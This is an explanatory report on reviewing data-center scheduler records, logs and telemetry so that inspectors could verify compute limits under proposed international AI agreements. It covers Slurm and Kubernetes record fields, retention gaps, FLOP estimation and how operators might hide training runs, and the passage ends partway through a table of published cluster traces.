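# Reviewing job scheduler records and workload logs in data-center inspections

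## What an inspector would want to know from a data center's records

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses networked computers and supplies them with power and cooling. The data centers that matter for AI policy hold accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Several proposed international agreements would limit what these facilities may compute and have inspectors check compliance. An inspector can count the chips and see whether they are running, but needs records to learn what they computed in the past. These records are the database of the software that assigned the work, the measurements the machines recorded of their own operation, and the facility's customer accounts and bills.

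No international inspection regime for AI data centers is in force as of early December 2026. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could enable verification, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published in September by the President of Finland's office. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in November, treats verification as urgent but sets up no inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is far more detailed. Published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, it is a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and inspectors would have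 physical access to chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. In November 2026 President Trump rejected global AI regulation at talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Claims about how AI inspections would work therefore rest on proposals, on what inspectors do in nuclear and chemical plants, and on how computer clusters already run.

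### Machines, jobs and people

Accelerators work in clusters, which are groups of machines connected by a fast network so that they can share one task. Users submit work to a cluster as jobs. Each job is a request to run a program on a certain number of accelerators for up to a certain number of hours. The scheduler, software such as Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns each job to specific machines and sets when it runs. It also stores a job record listing the user, the machines, the start and end times, and the outcome.

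The two kinds of AI work that matter most under the proposed rules are training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by passing data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. The two can be hard to separate on a real cluster, because in some training methods the model produces answers by inference and then learns from them.

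The operator runs the data center and controls its software and logs. In a shared facility, many of the jobs belong to tenants, customers who rent part of the capacity. A tenant may be an AI company much better known than the operator. The inspector comes from outside to check what the operator has declared. Technical papers call the inspector the "verifier" and the party under inspection the "prover". The main difficulty is that the operator's own systems produce most of the records the inspector would read.

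### Rules that reach into the past

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes two ways regulators can limit computing. They can limit speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which an inspector can check by identifying the chips, counting them and multiplying by the speed of each type. They can also limit the total number of operations (FLOP) used for something, usually a training run. Counting chips isn't enough to check that limit, because the total also depends on how long the chips worked and on what.

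The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the total computation used in a training run. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. To enforce these limits, an inspector must know how much computation each run used. For runs that need approval, the inspector must also know whether it was granted before the run began.

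A rule could also require a facility to spend at least a certain share of its time serving customers and at most a certain share on research. Scher and colleagues propose a similar scheme without set shares, in which monitoring starts by distinguishing inference on existing models from the training of new ones. A required split would need the most complete records, because the inspector would have to sort all of the facility's hours by purpose, whereas a cap on run size only requires finding the runs that exceed it.

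Some numbers help here. Take an imaginary facility, the example site, with 100,000 identical accelerators that each do 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. (A chip with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s would manage that at a utilization of 40 percent, utilization being the share of the peak that a job achieves.) The whole site then does

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and a run at the 10^24 limit takes

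10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 25,000 seconds, or just under seven hours.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The example site could do that much computation in 28 hours if one job could use every chip at the assumed efficiency, which is an optimistic assumption.

A GPU-hour is one accelerator allocated for one hour. At the example site, each GPU-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so a run at the treaty's ban threshold uses about 694,000 GPU-hours. The site has 876 million GPU-hours in a year, so the run would take up less than a tenth of one percent of annual capacity. The operator could complete it in a single night using the whole site, or in 29 days using 1,000 accelerators, which is one percent of the site.

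An inspector who visits four times a year will almost certainly miss a forbidden training run that lasts one night. Physical inspection is deployable today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Nuclear inspectors can take environmental samples to look for traces of material that should not be there, but an accelerator that finished a forbidden run yesterday looks the same as one that ran customers' queries all day. The finished model is evidence of the run, but the operator can copy it elsewhere and delete it, so inspectors have to rely on records to learn what ran between visits.

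### Declared and undeclared work

The most useful framework for deciding what an inspector should ask of a data center's records comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper with several authors from the research organization RAND. It adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. Companies that own or use large amounts of AI computing power would confidentially declare which clusters they have and what they used them for. The inspector would then check that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

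Each of these covers two cases. A declaration may be false, or it may be true but describe something forbidden. Undeclared work may run on a cluster the inspectors know about or on one they don't. Baker and colleagues number the resulting checks 1.A to 2.B.

| Check | Question at the example site | What job records can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Did the declared work happen as described? | Users, machines, sizes and dates to compare with the declaration; little about what a program computed |
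| 1.B | Does accurately described work obey the rules? | An estimate of computation to set against a cap, a start date to set against a licence; nothing about what a model can do |
| 2.A | Did the 100,000 declared accelerators do anything else? | A list of all jobs, whose hours ought to fit the hours available |
| 2.B | Does the operator have clusters that it never declared? | Very little |

The last column is an inference. Baker and colleagues build their regime from six layers: security features in chips, devices that tap the network, sensors for things like power, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The operator's ordinary scheduler records are not among them, but it is fairly easy to see where such records would fit.

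Suppose the operator declares that 2,000 accelerators spent March on inference for a shopping company. If the job record shows the same accelerators running one unbroken job for a research team, the inspector has reason to doubt the declaration (1.A). If the operator had instead declared a training run and reported its size honestly, the record would help the inspector estimate the computation and compare it with the cap (1.B). Job records can't be used to check many of the other rules that Baker and colleagues consider, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and limits on training data, because those require access to the model or the data.

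Records probably matter most for 2.A. An operator can leave a job out of a list of declared jobs, so the list proves little by itself. It is harder to fake if it has to account for every accelerator at every hour. Baker and colleagues base their framework on this idea, which they call compute accounting.

Even perfect records from the example site would not reveal a second site that nobody declared, so to find hidden clusters (2.B) the inspector must use satellites, chip sales and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, had identified the facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, in an effort that targeted only large sites. They also argue that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail.

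Baker and colleagues draw a blunt conclusion from their own scheme: a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check, because a cheating operator will choose the violation that the inspector is least likely to catch. Say the inspector has a 90 percent chance of noticing a misdescribed job and a 10 percent chance of noticing an omitted one. A rational cheat omits the job, and the 90 percent is worth very little. (They add that several small violations, spread over different checks, could complicate this.)

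A verification scheme can also work as designed and still miss runs that a strict treaty forbids, because those runs may be smaller than the scheme is meant to detect. The framework covers "large-scale" use, which Baker and colleagues define as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. At the low end, 2,000 of the example site's accelerators running for 60 days would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose starts at a quarter of that. Baker and colleagues warn that with methods built on sampling and approximation, it may be hard to distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

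### What inspectors would examine on site

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examine ten ways to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers, including visits to declared data centers. Most of their checklist for these visits covers the state of the site at the time. Inspectors would match the chips' identifiers against the declared inventory, confirm that only approved models are in use and that total computing power is below the limit, look for signs of tampering, and check security measures.

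Two items on the list cover past activity. The first is chip activity logs. Wasil and colleagues would require chips to keep these logs so that inspectors could verify that the chips served their declared purposes, stayed within agreed limits and ran only licensed code. The chip itself would produce the log, unlike a job record, which comes from the operator's scheduler. The second item is evidence of training runs, meaning records and transcripts of large-scale training. For visits to AI developers rather than data centers, they also suggest auditing documents and training transcripts, and possibly reviewing code and interviewing staff.

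Wasil and colleagues think that data center inspections will probably need chips with activity logs "in some form" to detect unauthorized training. That seems right for an operator who is determined to cheat. But a new requirement on chips does nothing about the chips already installed, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for all methods that depend on special hardware. Clusters already keep job records in order to function, so these might be much of what inspectors have to work with in the first years of an agreement.

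Inspectors could visit on a schedule or stay on site permanently. They could also come at short notice in response to a suspected violation. This is called a challenge inspection, and the rules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) allow it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, and five include reporting on how computing power is used. Only two would require computing providers to check who their customers are, so the proposals offer little basis for inspecting a cloud with many tenants.

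Some of the precedents that Wasil and colleagues offer fit better than others. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, but those inspectors counted warheads and bombers' weapons, which is more like counting chips than reading logs. OPCW inspections are a closer match because inspectors review a plant's records as well as touring it.

Wasil and colleagues name ways to evade each method. For data center inspections they list "concealing unauthorized hardware" and "doctoring logs", without explaining how an operator would do either. Hidden hardware does not appear in the records at all. Doctored logs are the more basic threat to a records review, because the same false entry can make a forbidden run look like permitted work and keep the total hours consistent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale of assurance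 for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice visits with hardware checks and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. The researchers who devised the scale judged its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could already review an honest operator's records, but to catch a dishonest one they need to know genuine records well enough to spot the entries a forger would forget to change.

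## The records that a computing job leaves behind

A large training job on an ordinary cluster leaves entries in half a dozen separate systems, which exist mostly to help engineers find faults and managers allocate machine time. The best documented belong to Slurm, an open-source scheduler. Its developer publishes detailed manuals, and administrators post their settings on a public mailing list. Most of this evidence comes from universities and general-purpose clouds. Large AI companies publish much less about their clusters, so an inspector there should expect the same kinds of record but not necessarily the same settings.

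### From submission to completion

Suppose a researcher at the example site wants to train a model on 1,024 accelerators, which fill 128 machines of eight accelerators each (Slurm's manuals call these machines "nodes"). She signs in to a login machine and submits a short script with the command sbatch. According to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, the command sends her request and her numeric user ID to the controller, a program called slurmctld that runs on a separate head machine. The login machine records little about the job. An optional plugin can copy every submission setting to the system log, but SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for the main configuration file, lists no such plugin as active by default.

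The controller checks that she is allowed to use that many machines, gives the job a number and puts it in the queue. It records this in its own plain-text log and sends a structured entry to a second program, slurmdbd, which stores the entry in a MySQL or MariaDB database. An inspector would want this database first, because it covers the whole cluster and anyone with access can search it. The entry includes the full command she typed, but it includes her script only if the operator has switched on script storage. The script would help an inspector because it would name the training program and often the data.

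When 128 machines become free, the controller assigns them and records the start time. Each machine runs its own Slurm program, slurmd, which writes its own log. According to SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide*, operators can also attach scripts that run at the start and end of every job, on both the head machine and the compute machines. The end script runs on every machine in the allocation, so a site that uses it to write a log line would have 128 lines for this job.

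The researcher's script now launches the training program with another command, srun. Each use of srun creates a "step", which gets its own record under the job. The controller sends srun a digitally signed credential. srun passes it to the first machine, where slurmd checks the signature and forwards the launch to the other machines. The controller takes no direct part in the launch, so the details of what started on which machine are in the machines' logs.

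When the program finishes, srun notifies the controller. The controller signals every machine to end the job, waits for the end scripts, and closes the database entry with an end time and an exit code. By default, it may clear the finished job's record from memory after 300 seconds. After that, records of the job remain only in the database and the text logs.

### An accounting entry, field by field

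Slurm's command for reading the database is sacct. The invented example below shows what it could print for the researcher's job if a machine broke down on the seventh day and Slurm put the job back in the queue.

| Field | First record | Second record | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobID | 481207 | 481207 | Job number |
| User | mkeller | mkeller | Who submitted it |
| Account | pretraining | pretraining | Project that the usage counts against |
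| Submit | 2026-03-02 18:05:12 | 2026-03-09 11:14:41 | Time of submission |
| Start | 2026-03-03 02:14:40 | 2026-03-09 11:20:05 | Time the job began to run |
| End | 2026-03-09 11:14:40 | 2026-03-20 05:20:05 | Time it stopped |
| NodeList | gpu[0129-0256] | gpu[0129-0186,0188-0257] | Machines it ran on |
| AllocTRES | node=128, gres/gpu=1024 | node=128, gres/gpu=1024 | Resources it received |
| State | NODE_FAIL | COMPLETED | How it ended |
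| ExitCode | 1:0 | 0:0 | Program's result, then any signal that stopped it |
| FailedNode | gpu0187 | (empty) | Machine whose failure ended the job |

The user and account fields identify a login name and a project, but the inspector needs other documents to connect these to a person and a company. NodeList is useful because it links the job to particular machines whose other records the inspector can check. The state COMPLETED means only that every process ended and the exit code was zero, which does not show that the training worked. A run that a user stops on purpose, perhaps because the model is already good enough, ends as CANCELLED.

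The example has two records because Slurm creates a separate record for each run of a requeued job, with a new submission time but the same job number. According to SchedMD's *sacct* documentation, the command shows only the most recent record for a job number unless the user requests duplicates. An inspector who did not request them would see 258 hours on 1,024 accelerators, or about 264,000 GPU-hours, and miss another 157,000. Large training jobs are especially likely to fail and restart because they run on many machines for a long time, so the undercount would be largest for the jobs that matter to inspectors.

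Other defaults can mislead in the same way. Without options, sacct covers only the local cluster since midnight, and an ordinary user sees only their own jobs. Searching by machine name is unreliable if the operator added or removed machines while jobs were running. The inspector should choose the query and watch it run, or take a copy of the whole database.

The line that gives 1,024 accelerators also depends on the operator having added GPUs to Slurm's list of tracked resources. Slurm tracks processors, memory and machines by default, but not GPUs. Once GPUs are added, it also records their memory and activity. Without that line, the inspector can still multiply 128 machines by eight GPUs each, provided that the job had the machines to itself. SchedMD warns that on a cluster with several GPU models, under some settings, a job that did not request a specific type may be recorded under a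 type it never used.

Slurm can also run without job accounting. It keeps no accounting records if the operator leaves the storage setting blank, and the "nojobs" option enforces usage limits without storing job records. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* suggests that option for sites that "don't really care about utilization". Even then, a simpler plugin may write a text file with each finished job's name, user, machines, times and exit status. An agreement that relies on job records would have to require accounting, because otherwise an operator could comply with it and have no job records.

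### Kubernetes keeps less by default

Many AI clusters use Kubernetes, either instead of Slurm or together with it. Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which are packages holding a program and the software it depends on. Its designers built it more for long-running services than for finite jobs, and it has no built-in equivalent of Slurm's accounting database. Users tell a central API server what they want to run, and Kubernetes starts the containers in groups called pods. For a batch task, the user creates a Job object that lists the container to run and the accelerators it needs. This object serves as a record of the task until it is deleted.

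That may not be long, because a user can set a time limit after which Kubernetes deletes a finished Job and its pods, as Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* describes. Users can set the limit when they create the Job or after it has finished, and administrators can set one for all users. Kubernetes also generates events, which are short notices that it has placed a pod on a machine or that a container has failed. Events are the nearest thing to Slurm's controller log, but Kubernetes keeps them for only one hour by default, according to *kube-apiserver*, the manual for the API server in version 1.33.

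The lasting record is the API server's audit log, if it exists. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that the server logs nothing until an administrator supplies a policy file, which sets how much of each request to keep. At the "Metadata" level, the log holds the user, the time and the kind of object, but not the body of the request, which contains the number of accelerators. An inspector reading a Metadata-level log could see that someone created a Job at 18:05, but not whether they requested eight accelerators or a thousand. The two fuller levels keep the body.

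Audit logs can have gaps even when the operator is honest. If the server sends its log to another machine, it buffers 10,000 events by default and drops any that overflow. It also counts the events it failed to export, so an inspector can ask for that count and check whether a gap matches a recorded failure. A stricter mode refuses a request if the server cannot log its arrival. That mode would suit an inspection regime, although a logging fault could then stop work across the cluster.

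Operators who run training on Kubernetes usually install an add-on, such as Kueue or Volcano, that queues jobs and starts all the parts of a job together. These add-ons create more objects that describe the job, but those objects are no more permanent than Kubernetes' own. By default, Volcano does not automatically delete finished jobs, but operators can turn this on.

### One entry for many jobs

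The main gap in job records is that a scheduler records only what users request from it. A user at the example site might ask Slurm for 125 machines for 60 days, start a second scheduler on them, and use it to assign all further work. The second scheduler could be another copy of Slurm, a small Kubernetes cluster, or a tool such as Ray, which spreads Python programs over many machines. The site's database would then hold a single job, with one user, one start and one end. The step records would add little, because Slurm creates an ordinary step only when a script calls srun, and the second scheduler launches programs in its own way.

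Those 1,000 accelerators deliver 1.44 million GPU-hours in 60 days, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at the example site's rate. That would be enough for two training runs at the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, or for thousands of small experiments that the treaty does not restrict. The outer entry would look the same in both cases, so the inspector can add the hours to the site's total but cannot tell how many runs they include.

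People do this for ordinary reasons. A team that holds on to its machines does not have to queue again after each experiment, and it can restart quickly when a machine fails. Slurm has a setting that lets only the system administrator's account allocate a group of machines, and SchedMD recommends it for machines under "a higher-level job manager". The nesting also works the other way round. NVIDIA's *slurm accounting* covers an installation in which Slurm's accounting program and its database run as pods inside Kubernetes. An inspector who read only the Kubernetes records there would see some long-lived pods and none of the jobs. (Slurm's own "reservations" are different. They set machines aside for certain users, but jobs inside them still get separate entries.)

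An inspector can treat any very long job as a cluster within the cluster and ask for the inner scheduler's records. In a shared facility those records belong to the tenant, and the operator may not have access to them. They may also disappear when the job ends, since an inner scheduler often stores its state in memory or on the machines assigned to the job. A rule could require anyone who runs an inner scheduler to declare it and export its job list. Without such a rule, the inspector has to look for evidence outside the schedulers.

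### Records outside the scheduler

Telemetry is the largest source of such evidence. On most clusters, a monitoring program reads each accelerator's temperature, power draw, memory use and activity at short intervals and sends the readings to a central database. Each reading is tied to a chip and a time but not to a user, so the inspector has to match readings to jobs using each job's machine list and start and end times. If a job appears as a single 60-day entry, the readings can show when its chips were busy and when they paused.

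The name "GPU utilization" is misleading, because NVIDIA's standard tools use it for the share of time during which the chip was running any program. A chip can score 100 percent while doing a small fraction of the arithmetic it is capable of, so the figure is good evidence that the chip was in use but poor evidence of how many operations it performed. Slurm can also record each job's energy use, but it does not do so by default, and the figure is accurate only for jobs that do not share their machines with other jobs.

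Faults also leave records. In the invented example, machine gpu0187 failed at 11:14 on March 9. Slurm stores such outages separately from jobs. Niflheim's *Slurm database*, which documents a research cluster in Denmark, lists one table for events and others for jobs, job scripts and hourly usage. The machine's system log would probably contain an error from the accelerator's driver. A technician would open a repair ticket, and if a chip had to go back to the manufacturer, the ticket would give its serial number and the manufacturer would have a matching record. Repair tickets are useful to inspectors because technicians write them without a treaty in mind. If a site claims its machines were idle for a month, tickets about training jobs crashing on them during that month would contradict the claim.

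Before a containerized job can start, each machine needs a copy of the container image, the file it uses to create the container. The machine downloads the image from a registry, whose log can show which machine fetched which image and when. Each image has a digest, a short code calculated from its contents, so an inspector with the digest and a copy of the image can check whether they match. A machine that already has the image may not download it again, so the lack of a download record does not show that the program never ran.

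Login records show which account connected to a machine, when, and from what network address. They can expose work that bypassed the scheduler, such as a program that an administrator started by hand. If the operator has set it up to do so, Slurm attaches these direct connections to the job that holds the machine and creates an extra step record for them.

The researcher's own program usually produces the most informative records about the model. Its printed output goes to a file, and the Slurm entry normally stores the file's path but not its contents. Many teams also use an experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, to which the training program regularly sends its settings and progress. A tracker may show the model's size, the amount of data processed and the loss, a measure of the model's error that normally falls during training. But the user decides what the program sends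 and can turn the tracker off, and an outside company that has no contract with the operator may hold the data.

Some other records, such as cloud providers' bills to tenants and the logs of network switches and storage systems, have different owners and need different checks.

### Why an old record may be missing

Slurm keeps job, step and event records in its database indefinitely unless the operator sets a time limit, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for the database program's settings. Busy sites often set one because the database becomes hard to manage as it grows. One Harvard cluster kept every type of record for six months, after which Slurm moved the records to archive files (Edmon, 2022, *SlurmDB Archive settings?*). An inspector could ask for those files and load them into another copy of the database.

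The archive exists only because the Harvard administrators turned archiving on. By default, Slurm does not archive the records it purges, and if the operator turns archiving on without choosing a location, the files go to /tmp, a directory for temporary files that many systems clear automatically. An operator can easily lose years of records by accident. In a 2023 SchedMD support ticket, *not enough job data stored in slurm database*, a site had found less history than it expected, and the support engineer asked for the configuration file and checked whether a purge was on. An inspector should do the same. Totals for each account may survive after the individual job records are gone, because Slurm applies a separate time limit to the totals.

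Entries can also fail to reach the database. If slurmdbd stops, the controller queues its messages and delivers them later, but it starts dropping them once the queue is full. The default queue length is 10,000 messages or a figure based on the number of machines and the job limit, whichever is larger. For the example site, with 12,500 machines and Slurm's default limit of 10,000 jobs, the queue holds 70,000 messages. A long outage on a busy site could exceed that and leave an unintentional gap in the records.

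Text logs disappear much sooner, because the system "rotates" them, starting a new file at intervals and deleting the oldest. The sample settings in Slurm's manual keep five old files. Amazon's managed cluster service, SageMaker HyperPod, by default starts a new file at 50 MB and keeps two old ones, according to AWS's *Slurm log rotations*, so each log never holds much more than 150 MB. How many days that covers depends on how busy the cluster is. Some sites take more care to preserve their logs. *Correct way to do logrotation* (Timony, 2023) describes daily rotation at Harvard Medical School with ten old files, plus a script that first copies the logs to separate storage.

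These settings determine which records an inspector who visits every three months can read. A Slurm database with default settings would cover the whole period, but Kubernetes events would cover only the last hour before the visit. A Kubernetes audit log might cover the last month, since Tenable's *CIS Kubernetes v1.9.0 Level 1 Master.audit*, a file for checking clusters against a widely used security standard, recommends keeping logs for at least 30 days. Login logs tend to last about as long. The settings in Google's *rsyslog r1.logrotate*, for a Google operating system, rotate them weekly and keep four old files, and Red Hat's *Log Rotation* gives the same figures in its sample configuration.

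A missing record is therefore weak evidence of cheating until the inspector knows how long the site normally keeps such records. If the configuration sets a six-month limit, the inspector should expect records from eight months ago to be missing, but a gap from two months ago needs an explanation. The configuration file shows only the current limit, so the inspector also needs earlier versions in case the operator shortened the limit just before the visit. An operator can pass off deliberate deletion as routine much more easily if the agreement sets no minimum retention period. Requiring operators to keep job entries, outage records and audit logs for a year or more would remove most of the innocent explanations for gaps, and at least for job entries it would take little storage.

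The table lists the main records, with retention periods from the manuals and sites above where they give one.

| Record | What it shows | Who can write to it | Usual retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm accounting entry | User, machines, accelerators, times, outcome | Slurm; anyone with the database password; some comment fields stay editable after the job ends | No limit by default; six months before archiving at Edmon's site |
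| Slurm controller and machine logs | Scheduling decisions, launches, errors | Slurm; system administrators | Five old files in SchedMD's sample; two of 50 MB at AWS |
| Kubernetes Job object | Container, requested accelerators, result | The user; cluster administrators | Until someone deletes it or its time limit expires |
| Kubernetes events | Placement of pods, failures | Kubernetes components; cluster administrators | One hour |
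| Kubernetes audit log | Who asked the API server for what | API server; system administrators | Off by default; 30 days or more under the CIS standard |
| Accelerator telemetry | Activity, power, temperature and memory for each chip | Monitoring software; its administrators | Each site decides |
| Outage records and repair tickets | When a machine was out of service, and why | Slurm and administrators; technicians | No limit by default for Slurm's outage records; each site decides for tickets |
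| Image registry log | Which machine downloaded which program, and when | Registry software; its administrators | Each registry's owner decides |
| Login records | Which account connected, when and from where | Operating system; system administrators | About four weeks |
| Experiment tracker | Model settings, progress of training | The user's own program; the tracker's host | Depends on the user and the host |

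## Estimating past training from job records

A job entry holds two of the four numbers that an inspector needs to estimate how much computation a job did: how many accelerators it had, and for how long. The inspector has to find the other two, the chip's peak rate and the utilization, elsewhere. The estimate is

FLOP = accelerators × seconds × peak rate × utilization.

At the example site's rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each accelerator, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's AI law SB 53, would need

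10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 accelerator-seconds, or about 69 million GPU-hours.

Using half the site's accelerators (50,000), the run would take about 58 days. An inspector starts from the job records instead, adding up the GPU-hours of a suspected run and multiplying by 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour to estimate its total compute. The arithmetic is simple, but the inspector first has to choose a peak rate and a utilization, and decide which jobs belong to the run.

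### Peak rate and utilization

The peak rate depends on the chip model and the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Many recent chips have twice the peak rate at 8 bits that they have at 16, but a job entry does not normally include the format.

A benchmark from a Japanese cluster shows how much the assumed arithmetic precision matters. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports a standard training test, based on the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, on 256 NVIDIA H100 chips. The test took 105 minutes at an average of 757 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP in total. That rate is 38 percent of the H100's 8-bit peak. An inspector who had only the job entry and assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization would estimate 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly half the true figure. The gap may grow. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post by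 backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, puts the 8-bit advantage at 4.4 times on NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips.

Utilization also varies. On the same benchmark, it ranged from 36 to 41 percent as Konishi and colleagues changed the number of machines. ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55 percent on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults. The table applies a similar range to the 69 million GPU-hours above.

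| Utilization | 16-bit, peak 10^15 FLOP/s | 8-bit, peak 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 55% | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 100% (impossible in practice) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The plausible estimates differ by almost a factor of four, and a 10^26 threshold falls within that range. The last row assumes peak throughput, which no program can exceed, so a run that used less than about 14 million GPU-hours on these chips cannot have reached 10^26 FLOP, even in 8-bit format. Chips with faster 4-bit arithmetic would lower that figure further. If job records are genuine and complete, they can therefore show with some confidence that a small run stayed below the threshold, but they rarely prove that a run near the threshold crossed it.

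An inspector should not use the "GPU utilization" reading from telemetry as the missing value in the formula. On SAKURAONE, the median reading for jobs on 17 to 32 machines was 98.4 percent. If those jobs ran about as efficiently as the benchmark, using that reading would give an estimate more than twice the actual computation.

The training program's own output gives a better number. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a short piece of text. At the 708 tokens per second that each chip processed in the 256-chip benchmark, this gives

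6 × (175 × 10^9) × 708 ≈ 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s,

close to the published 757 trillion. The agreement isn't independent evidence, since engineers usually calculate utilization from token counts in the first place. But the method spares the inspector from guessing the utilization or the number format. It does need the model's size and the number of tokens, and both come from logs that the user controls.

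Clusters with more than one chip model need a separate sum for each. *BootSeer* (2025) describes a large organization's cluster that combines H800, A100 and V100 chips. Under some settings, Slurm can record the wrong chip type for a job. Because an H800's 16-bit peak is about eight times a V100's, that mistake would distort the estimate more than any error in the utilization.

### One run, many jobs

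The formula applies to a single job, but the proposed limits apply to a training run, and a large run usually spans several jobs. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) define a "job run" as one or more scheduler jobs that belong to the same training task, possibly under different job numbers. They studied two Slurm clusters at Meta where no job could last longer than seven days. Under that rule, the 58-day run at the example site would appear as at least nine jobs.

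The same rule could split a forbidden run into jobs that each look permissible. A job that holds 4,000 accelerators for seven days uses 672,000 GPU-hours, or 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training. If a second such job continues from where the first stopped, the two together use nearly twice the limit, even if nobody falsifies any records.

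Faults interrupt runs much more often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. On Meta's older A100 chips, Kokolis and colleagues found that the average time between failures was inversely proportional to job size. They measured 7.9 hours for jobs of 1,024 GPUs and projected 1.8 hours for 16,384. Scaling both sets of figures to 50,000 accelerators suggests that the 58-day run would stop between 1,400 and 2,400 times.

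Training can resume after these stops because the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to continue. To reconstruct a run, an inspector could start with the largest jobs and group them by user, project account and working directory. Within each group, the inspector could then look for jobs that start soon after another ends and use the same number of accelerators on nearly the same machines. The invented job 481207 fits this pattern because its second record lists the same 128 machines as its first, except that gpu0257 has replaced the broken gpu0187. A matching container image or code version is further evidence that the jobs belong to the same run.

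Checkpoints are the best evidence that two job records belong to the same training run. If the first record's output ends at training step 61,300 and the second begins by loading a checkpoint from step 61,000, the two are almost certainly one run that repeated 300 steps. A user can change the account, job name and machines between jobs, but a run cannot continue without its last checkpoint.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reconstructs two training runs from early 2023 at Acme, a data center belonging to Shanghai AI Laboratory. The researchers used the start and end times of each submission and the first and last step numbers in the program logs. The first run, for a model with 104 billion parameters, lost a good deal of progress each time it went back to an old checkpoint. The second, for a 123-billion-parameter model a month later, saved checkpoints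 more often and lost less. The researchers worked for the laboratory and had access to the program logs, which an outside inspector may not get.

A compute limit could count repeated training steps twice, because the chips did the arithmetic twice, or once, because the model benefited only once. The difference is probably modest on a well-run cluster, since Meta kept more than 90 percent of its Llama 3 training time productive. Other choices about what to count can matter more. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that such technical ambiguities create loopholes in rules with thresholds, and they propose seven principles for accounting standards that are harder to game.

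One such ambiguity is where a run begins. Developers often start from an existing model and train it further, so several models can descend from one checkpoint. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) includes an unusually clear ledger of the GPU-hours used to train one released model. The stages, from continued pretraining to reinforcement learning, add up to about 53,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H200 chips. At the example site's rate, which is reasonable for an H200 doing 16-bit arithmetic, that is 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP, inside the band where the draft treaty would require approval and monitoring. The ledger leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. The cluster's job records should include all of these, so an inspector would find more GPU-hours in the records than in the ledger even if the developer had not cheated.

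An inspector who groups jobs into training runs can mistakenly combine separate runs or split a single one. A team that tries ten settings for the same model on the same machines will produce ten similar jobs in a row, which an inspector could mistake for one long run. A run that moves to another cluster halfway through will look like two runs. The inspector can resolve these cases only with the checkpoints or with logs that show the step numbers.

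### What published traces contain

A cluster trace is a data set of job records, often with telemetry, that an operator has released or analysed for research. The table compares three traces.

| Cluster | Accelerators | Period | Where the GPU time went | How jobs ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos, one of Acme's two language-model clusters | 2,416 A100s | March to August 2023 | 94% to pretraining, which made up 3.2% of jobs | About 40% of jobs failed across both clusters |
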